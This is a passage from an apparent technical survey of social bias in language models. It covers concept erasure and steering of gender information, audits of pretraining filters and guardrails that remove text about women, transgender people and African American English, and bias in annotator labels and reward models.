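gap between women and men = (share of nurses among women − share among men) × (average for nurses − average for surgeons)

The gap can be zero only if women and men are equally likely to be nurses or if the score doesn't distinguish nurses from surgeons. He and colleagues tested LEACE on images of faces and on chest X-rays, not on text. With all four models they applied to the faces, the erased attribute was still readable among images with the same task label. Their alternative equalises the averages within each label. The attribute can still be guessed from the label, as when someone assumes that a nurse is a woman, but a linear probe can't learn anything more about it.

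Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed the problem and adapted INLP by training each probe on people from one randomly chosen occupation. This may be why their gap stayed at 9.5 points even though they retrained the occupation classifier after erasure. But INLP also removed far more dimensions than LEACE, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Erasing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is strongly associated with the label being predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets, using African American English as a sign of the writer's race and varying how closely it was associated with sentiment. When the dialect was equally common in happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy on sentiment from 76% to 75% and the gap between groups from 19 points to 16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in the dialect, accuracy fell from 84%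 to 67% and the gap from 45 points to 15. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from using race as a clue to sentiment, which erasure is meant to prevent.

### Same average, different spread

Even perfect linear erasure leaves differences between groups that don't affect their averages. Take two equally large groups whose values on some feature follow bell curves around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. A linear probe trained in the usual way is only 50% accurate, because the averages are equal. But values far from zero nearly all come from the wider group. The best rule assigns a value to the wider group if it is more than about 1.57 from zero. This is right for 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide one, or 74% overall.

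A linear rule with a single cut-off also beats chance here. Assigning only values above 1.57 to the wider group is right 62% of the time. The theorem still holds because it concerns the loss that a probe minimises in training, not the accuracy of every possible cut-off. A developer who relies on a probe with 50% accuracy can therefore miss even some simple rules that predict the attribute.

A linear projection could hide the groups in this example only by deleting the feature. A nonlinear eraser could keep the feature's sign, which is equally likely to be positive in both groups, and discard only its distance from zero. Nonlinear methods can therefore preserve more information for the same degree of protection, but they are harder to design. Some earlier methods mapped the vectors into a richer space and then applied linear erasure there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness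 in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) states that this protects only against probes that are linear in the same space.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. They minimise a distance based on the similarity k(x, y) of pairs of vectors, which is near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones:

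distance² = average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the groups overlap completely, vectors are as similar across groups as within them, so the distance is zero. In the example above, vectors in the narrow group would be more similar to each other than to those in the wide group, so the distance would be positive despite the equal averages. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer gives more protection but loses more information. A variant applies LEACE first, because approximately matching the distributions doesn't guarantee equal averages.

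### What nonlinear erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues compared earlier methods on biographies and tweets, and reported the most accurate of several nonlinear probes. With the best earlier method, probe accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, reduced it to about chance. It changes the vectors gradually over several rounds, each of which reduces a general measure of their statistical dependence on the attribute. Accuracy on the main task fell in the process, and it fell more when the method had no task labels indicating what to preserve.

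Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost. They train an encoder e, which compresses a vector x into a code, and a decoder d, which reconstructs x from the code and the person's recorded gender c. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · dependence(e(x), c)

Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalises the encoder if the code does. The weight λ sets the balance between reconstruction and erasure. The table compares the methods on Bias in Bios at similar levels of remaining gender information. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

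| Model that produced the vectors | Gender probe, approximate accuracy | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

In the experiments with INLP and LEACE, simpler classifiers reached about 80% on BERT's vectors before any erasure, so the new method probably lowers the score on BERT by about six points. The figures may slightly overstate the method's performance, because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs. Gender also remains noticeably easier to detect in the Llama result than in the others.

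Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy less on vectors from more capable models. Given task labels, Obliviator removed gender almost completely from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy. They conclude that the loss depends partly on how a model has entangled gender with occupation, not only on how the two are related in the world. They also found that the loss grows when the data used for erasure are skewed, as Ravfogel and colleagues had found for INLP.

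No method yet guarantees complete nonlinear erasure in practice. Simai and colleagues prove that their method would achieve it if reconstruction were perfect and the code were independent of gender, but ordinary training may not meet those conditions. The proof also assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of occupations. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the general problem is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, because a vector could in principle hide an attribute as thoroughly as encryption does.

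### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

One objection to all of these tests is that a probe is a new classifier trained only to find the attribute. Its success shows that the model's representations contain the information, but not that the original model's decisions depend on it.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found evidence that the two can diverge. They studied accidental links in inference and fact-checking data, such as the tendency of models to infer that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever it repeats part of it. The debiasing methods they tested start with a weak model that learns the accidental link. One of them then trains the main model with the loss

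−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example gets a weight of only 0.01 when γ is 2. At a probability of 0.3, the weight is 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the accidental link doesn't explain.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect whether the hypothesis repeated part of the premise. Because accuracy alone can be misleading, they measured how far the probe's predictions compressed the list of correct answers. A higher compression score means the feature is easier to extract. The table shows selected results for BERT trained on the inference dataset MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on misleading pairs from the HANS test, where the hypothesis repeats part of the premise but doesn't follow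 from it.

| Version of BERT | Compression score | Accuracy on misleading examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on MNLI | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Most robust debiased version | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The debiased model made far fewer mistakes of this kind, yet the repeated words were easier to detect from its vectors. Raising γ, which strengthens the debiasing, also made the feature easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, the bias was easier to extract from more robust models. The exception was negation in MNLI, where the correlation between robustness and extractability was −0.26. This pattern is only a tendency, since each correlation rests on only six to eight models and the bias was harder to extract from a few debiased models than from the ordinary one.

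The result may be less paradoxical than it looks, because a model may need to recognise repeated words to avoid relying too much on them, and information about negation is useful for understanding a sentence. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that extractable bias isn't necessarily harmful. They studied accidental links. Whether the same holds for gender, and how well extractable gender predicts unfair decisions, are separate questions.

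A more direct test than probing is to erase the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, but erasing them did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, so probing alone would have misidentified where the model relied on them most.

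The objection is strongest for a finished system that nobody will retrain. If a developer passes the vectors to someone who trains a new classifier, that classifier can easily start using information the old one ignored, as happened when the LEACE classifier was refitted and its gap rose from 8.4 to 15.8 points. No later classifier could use an attribute that was completely absent from the vectors, but finding the attribute with a probe doesn't show that a classifier uses it, so the developer still has to test the decisions.

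### Erasure in models that write text

Erasing gender from a classifier's input takes one step, but a model that writes text computes new vectors for every word in every layer. Changing one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recover the attribute from elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which fits LEACE to the first layer, passes the erased vectors to the next, and repeats this through the last layer.

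Researchers tested erasure at every layer by removing information about parts of speech from the language models LLaMA and Pythia. In the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, this raised the average prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The experiment shows that erasing an attribute from every layer is feasible. But the models evidently rely heavily on parts of speech, so the result gives little idea of how much erasing gender would increase the error.

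Developers more often steer a model by adding or removing a direction in its vectors as it generates text. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction is a special case of LEACE, in which the vectors average zero and their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When those conditions don't hold, plain removal may leave the groups' averages unequal or change the vectors more than necessary. Researchers have also tried affine edits (a linear change plus a fixed shift) on language models in hiring tests.

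Steering can change a model's output without hiding the original attribute. Simai and colleagues took vectors that Llama-2-7B had computed from biographies and converted them to the opposite gender. With three existing methods, the model favoured words for the new gender at least 81% of the time. However, new probes could then identify the person's original gender with 89% to 99% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the conversion. Their own encoder and decoder lowered the probes' accuracy on gender to 63.3%, but accuracy on occupations also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

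Replacing the vectors at every word also degraded the text. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable under the unmodified model, went from 2.28 to 8.97. In a similar experiment on toxic language with Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and the text was unusable. Encoding and decoding the vectors without steering did similar damage, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction. A gentler version adds to the original vector only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two genders. It kept perplexity at 2.46 in the gender experiment, but because it retains the original vector, it steers the model without erasing the attribute.

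In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid reconstruction by changing only selected neurons. They first look for words that especially skew a model's predictions about a person's group, such as "gentle" and "nurturing" for gender in Llama-3.1. They then estimate how much each input to the model's final layer contributes to this skew, and hold the most influential inputs at a constant value. The method needs no retraining, and they report less bias in three language models with little loss of general performance. It targets the model's choice of words, so a lower score on a stereotype test wouldn't show that the attribute could no longer be read from the model's representations.

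## Filters on web text and the groups they remove

Developers who train a language model from scratch can address bias before the model has any representations to edit, by choosing which web pages enter the pretraining corpus. They rely on filters because nobody can read billions of pages. Most filters remove text by or about some groups more often than others, but the groups differ by filter.

### How a filter decides

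The simplest filter uses a word list and removes every page that contains a listed word, regardless of context. Other filters use a toxicity classifier to score each page or sentence and remove those that score above a threshold. Some newer pipelines combine the two by running a classifier only on pages that contain a listed word.

A quality classifier doesn't look for harm at all. Developers train it to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. A common version calculates

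score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))

where xⱼ records how often word j occurs on page x, wⱼ is positive for words that are more typical of the reference collection, and b is a constant. The program then keeps the pages above a cutoff, or samples high-scoring pages more often.

"Quality" here means resemblance to the reference collection, and a text can resemble that collection in irrelevant ways. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose reference was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in the web corpus, so the classifier gave short texts higher scores.

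In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose websites such preferences affect. They collected self-descriptions from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Some of the quality classifiers in effect selected pages by topic. Even simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, which DeepMind had used for its model Gopher, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. They also removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% of pages by counsellors. Language filters can also remove English text from countries where English isn't the main language, because they assume each page is in one language.

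### The C4 word list

Google built the corpus C4 from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl and removed every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, includes the word "sex" as well as slurs.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The word list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%. Those pages contained 21% of all the words because they were, on average, more than three times as long as the rest. Any word list is more likely to remove longer pages. If each word has a probability q of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of n words is kept with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 10,000, the list removes about 5% of 500-word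 pages and 18% of 2,000-word pages.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters of similar content. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They read a sample of 50 such pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

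In the audit, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to estimate which American dialect each page most resembled. The word list removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. They recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

### Seven filters on the same pages

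Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers had filtered out harmful text. They found eight strategies, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and human review. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of such filtering. Recent reports tended to give less detail than those from a few years earlier. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* finds that developers who report filtering for safety don't describe their methods or how much text they remove. Outside researchers can therefore test only the filters that are public.

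Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. Software found people's names and matched them to Wikipedia and its database Wikidata, which supplied their gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

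| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
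| Quality, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times.

The five filters that look for harm removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, although the differences for Perspective are tiny. Both quality filters removed men more often, and they removed far more text. The paper's summary that filtering affects women most therefore holds only for the harm filters. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The figures in the table imply that the C4 word list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Using both filters could therefore raise women's share of mentions, even though the total number of mentions of women would fall. The OpenWebText filter removed about 7,300 mentions of Western women per sample, compared with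 about 930 for the word list.

Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality filters aside because they don't reliably remove harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the loss of mentions of men is not a side effect of removing harm. This is a good reason to analyse the two kinds of filter separately, but mentions removed by either kind are missing from the corpus. The evidence supports the claim that harm filters remove women more often, but not that pretraining filters as a whole do.

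The harm filters removed some of the text about women because of its subject. Among the Western women they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. The removed men had much the same occupations as men in general. Whether the gap is a fault therefore depends partly on whether a developer wants to exclude pornography. The word list also makes mistakes. "Dick" was one of its five most frequent matches, and since every sentence in the test names a person, some of the matches may be men called Dick. If so, the list removes some men only because of their names, and the gap for sexual content is larger than it appears in the table.

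Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so the two remove largely different text. The experiment covers only people prominent enough to appear in Wikidata, where men outnumber women and Westerners outnumber people from elsewhere. It can't show how filters treat text about ordinary people or about groups in general.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

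In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at terms for groups as well as names. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from the same Common Crawl release. Guardrails are models that check a system's inputs and outputs for harm while it is in use. The table shows how often each filter and guardrail flagged sentences that mention people of different genders. "Cisgender" describes people whose gender matches the one recorded at birth.

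| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

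The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often. The other three filters showed little difference, or a small one in the opposite direction for transgender people.

The paper states that it calculated these percentages among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not among all mentions, which is why they are so much higher than the 2% to 4% that the same word list removed in the earlier study. The figures don't quite fit that description, though. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3%.

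Comparing only flagged sentences can show a difference between groups when there is none. Suppose the web sample contains 10,000 sentences about each group, and the word list flags 300 in both. Other filters flag another 100 sentences about transgender people and another 300 about cisgender people. The word list then accounts for 75% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 50% of those about cisgender people, although it removes 3% of all sentences about each group. The real difference could also be larger than the published one. To settle the question, researchers would need the rates among all sentences about each group, or a test that changes only the identity term in a sentence.

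The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central America. The word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier only 8.1%. The paper gives no sentence count for the region beyond a minimum of 50 for inclusion. There must be at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, and even one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to at least 0.3%. But hundreds of sentences can come from a few websites, and rates so close to 100% could reflect many copies of the same sexual advertisement. Without a count of separate pages, the result is weak evidence about the region.

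Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary flagged text, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. They also judged single sentences, whereas C4's developers removed whole pages.

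Their written reasons show why a larger panel might not settle the matter. They wanted to remove 41 sentences because the text treated sex workers as commodities, but keep 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers less visible. In 76 cases they wanted to keep practical information, such as a description of how to examine a wart, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged for toxicity or harmful portrayals of people. Many of these may be harmless, since the students often overruled the guardrails, but a filter can remove too much text about a group and still leave abuse in the corpus.

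### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined how much African American Language, their term for African American English, remains in 12 open corpora and how authentic it is. Using the same dialect classifier as the C4 audit, they identified the dialect in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most corpora, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

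By their counts, the C4 word list reduces the number of documents assigned to the dialect from 447,032 to 280,604, a fall of 37%. But even without the word list, these documents make up only 0.11% of the corpus. The web pages that developers collect contain so little of the dialect that dropping this filter would hardly change its share.

The true share may be even lower. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts and judged whether each contained features of the dialect.

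| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Share with features of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The more confident the classifier was, the less often the annotators agreed with it. Many of the documents were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% in the C4 audit therefore applies to pages that this classifier labeled as the dialect, many of which don't contain it.

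The annotators thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect in the filtered corpus were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and others were company posts that imitated the dialect to sell something. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance, so that figure reflects individual opinions. About 12% of the documents assigned to the dialect shared at least eight consecutive word fragments with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech.

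Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 web texts classified as African American Language and an equal number classified as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. This is weaker evidence of dialect bias than it seems, because many of the texts may not be in the dialect. The classifier gave each of them a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American Language, but in C4 only about 30% of texts that met this threshold contained features of the dialect. If the same is true of this sample, the lower scores may be due to lists of search terms rather than the dialect.

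A second test used text of known origin, and 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations in the dialect higher than lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, however. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. The test had no matching transcripts in White Mainstream English, so it doesn't show whether the filters treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

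Filtering can also change how prominent a dialect's features are in the remaining text. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the C4 word list removed any pages, but was much less prominent afterwards. Since some features are more common in particular regions or social classes, a filter may affect some speakers of the dialect more than others.

### What stricter filtering costs

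A lower threshold on a toxicity classifier removes more abuse but also more harmless text, especially text about groups whose names often appear near abuse. Anthropic describes a similar choice for text about dangerous subjects. Its researchers scored each document for harmfulness and found that different thresholds gave different trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

The benefit of removing abuse also depends on what happens after pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, into C4. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those that had seen some toxic text ended up less toxic than those that had seen none. Probes could detect toxicity more accurately in their representations, which may be why steering worked better.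 The finding weakens the case for strict filtering when a developer controls the finished system, but not when others can use the unsteered model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models that see less toxic text in pretraining also become worse at recognising it. The paper's method filters individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. In its experiments on medical text, models trained with token filtering were easier to train to refuse medical questions than models trained with document filtering. Token filtering could keep most of a long page that contains one word on a blocklist, but the experiments didn't test how it affects mentions of social groups.

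### Thresholds, tags and new sources

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each dialect, so that the filter removes the same share of harmless text in all of them:

P(score > t_d | harmless text in dialect d) = α for every dialect d

Here t_d is the threshold for dialect d and α is the share of harmless text the developer is willing to lose. Suppose 1% of harmless pages in one dialect and 6% in another score above 0.8. Raising the second dialect's threshold to 0.95 might reduce its loss to 1% too. But if 90% of abusive pages in that dialect score above 0.8 and only 60% above 0.95, the share of abuse that remains rises from 10% to 40%. Speakers of the dialect may be the targets of that abuse.

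The method also requires a reliable way to identify dialect, and the annotators' judgements in "Data Caricatures" suggest that this is lacking for web text. It also needs trustworthy examples of harmless text, but toxicity labels can carry dialect bias. A developer can still measure the problem without changing any thresholds. For instance, Dolma's creators checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a filter list also publish how often it flags different groups.

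Tagging keeps unsafe text in the training data but marks it as unsafe. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a program inserts a special marker at random points in passages that a classifier labels unsafe. The markers amount to 5% of the passage's length and never appear in other text, so the model learns to associate them with unsafe content. When the model later generates text, the program steers it away from continuations likely to produce the marker.

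Tagging text instead of deleting it keeps mentions of groups in the data but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly tags harmless queer slang as unsafe, the model learns the slang but also learns to associate it with the tag. Steering the model away from the tag could then make it avoid the slang or the people who use it. A developer who tags text therefore needs to check false alarms by group as carefully as one who deletes it.

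Human review can catch some of these mistakes. In the 2026 version of their paper, Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide people who curate the data, rather than to delete text automatically. People can't check every flagged page in a corpus of this size, but they can check samples for each group or choose which websites to include. The developers of the language model BLOOM chose websites by organising events where researchers drew up a list of sites to collect.

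Adding sources addresses a shortage of text that no filter setting can fix. *SLAyiNG* presents a collection of queer slang and uses its 3,405 harmless examples to continue pretraining a small model, OLMo-1B. The model's score on WinoQueer, a test of bias against queer people, improved for every community the test covers. The paper also compares models trained on different mixtures of web text and finds that those with less measured bias tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. A model can therefore score low on bias and still predict a group's language poorly, so a developer who adds text needs to measure both.

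The added text also has to be authentic. More lyrics and company posts would increase the amount of African American Language in a corpus without representing how most speakers talk. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources together with speakers of the dialect, and warn that collecting their words without consent could expose private information. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. For those users, the added text would be meant to help a model understand the dialect rather than write in it.

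## Bias in human labels and preference judgments

Toxicity filters and classifiers learn from labels that people assigned, and changing which texts are in a dataset doesn't correct those labels. If annotators judged one group's language too harshly, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

### Balanced texts with biased labels

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of texts in two dialects, A and B, and the same share of texts in each is offensive. The annotators recognise every offensive text, but they also mark some harmless ones as offensive, mostly in dialect B.

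| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really offensive | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless but marked offensive | 40 | 200 |
| Total marked offensive | 240 | 400 |
| Share of harmless texts marked offensive | 5% | 25% |

Balancing the number of texts would not help here, because the numbers already match. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would flag a quarter of the harmless texts in dialect B. If the same annotators had labelled the test data, the developer would measure no false positives.

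The developer could also balance the labels by giving the 400 texts labeled offensive in dialect B about 47% of their normal weight. By weight, 24% of the text in each dialect would then be labeled offensive. But half of those 400 texts are harmless, so about 14% of the harmless text in dialect B, by weight, would still have the wrong label, compared with 5% in dialect A. The 200 texts that really are offensive would also lose more than half their weight, so the classifier might miss more abuse in that dialect.

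### Labels for African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely annotators were to have marked it "offensive" in one widely used dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in another (0.36). These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong, since the creators of the first dataset collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech list, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets in each dialect.

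The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first classifier wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had marked as not offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These were errors by the annotators' standard, so the classifiers treated African American English more harshly than the annotators had.

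To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. Workers could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

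| Information given | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of personal offence.

The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it does not show which labels are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that prompts about the speaker can strengthen annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. The method also depends on identifying the dialect correctly, which was difficult for the web texts in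 "Data Caricatures".

Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those with more conservative views rated African American English as more toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the same research found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the dialect as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. A developer can therefore get different labels for the same posts by recruiting different people.

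### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets keep only the label that a majority of annotators chose. If members of a group make up a tenth of the annotators and three randomly chosen annotators label each text, the group has a majority on fewer than 3% of the texts. On the rest, its members can affect the label only if an annotator outside the group agrees with them.

One alternative is a soft label, which records the share s of annotators who chose a label. If two of three people called a comment offensive, s is 2/3. Training then minimises

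−[ s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p) ]

where p is the model's probability that the comment is offensive. This is lowest when p equals s, so the model learns to be 67% sure instead of certain. Another alternative is to train a separate output for each annotator, which also preserves who disagreed. Soft labels record a minority's view but don't give it any extra weight. If only a tenth of the annotators understand a dialect, they contribute only about a tenth of the average soft label.

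*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared all three methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts.

| Training method | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary |
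|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover the information lost in a majority vote, and that developers should change how they collect labels. But their measure of accuracy counts the majority label as correct. When three annotators split two to one, one picked at random would match that label only 67% of the time, so some gap in accuracy between agreed and disputed posts is unavoidable. They also averaged the separate outputs into one prediction, which again hides the minority's view. The results support only the narrower conclusion that keeping the disagreement made the models less overconfident but no better at predicting the majority label.

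Results from an Arabic dataset are more encouraging, but mixed. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each was sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two language models on each dialect separately and on all three together, which gave eight combinations. In seven of them, soft labels brought the predicted share of "sexist" votes closer to the real one on disputed comments, but in six they moved it further away on unanimous comments. The models had become less certain in general and had not reliably learned which comments people dispute.

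Soft labels seem more useful when a majority vote would hide most examples of a category. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, while one trained on majority labels found 60.8%. The models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

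Predicting individual annotators' labels is harder. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to do this on four datasets. On the irony dataset, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Giving this system examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped greatly, but adding the annotator's demographics made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results by including annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well such systems predict new people's labels.

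### How a reward model learns

Preference data raises the same problem in a different form, because judges choose between two answers instead of labelling one text. A reward model r gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to the prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

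Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model to minimise

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

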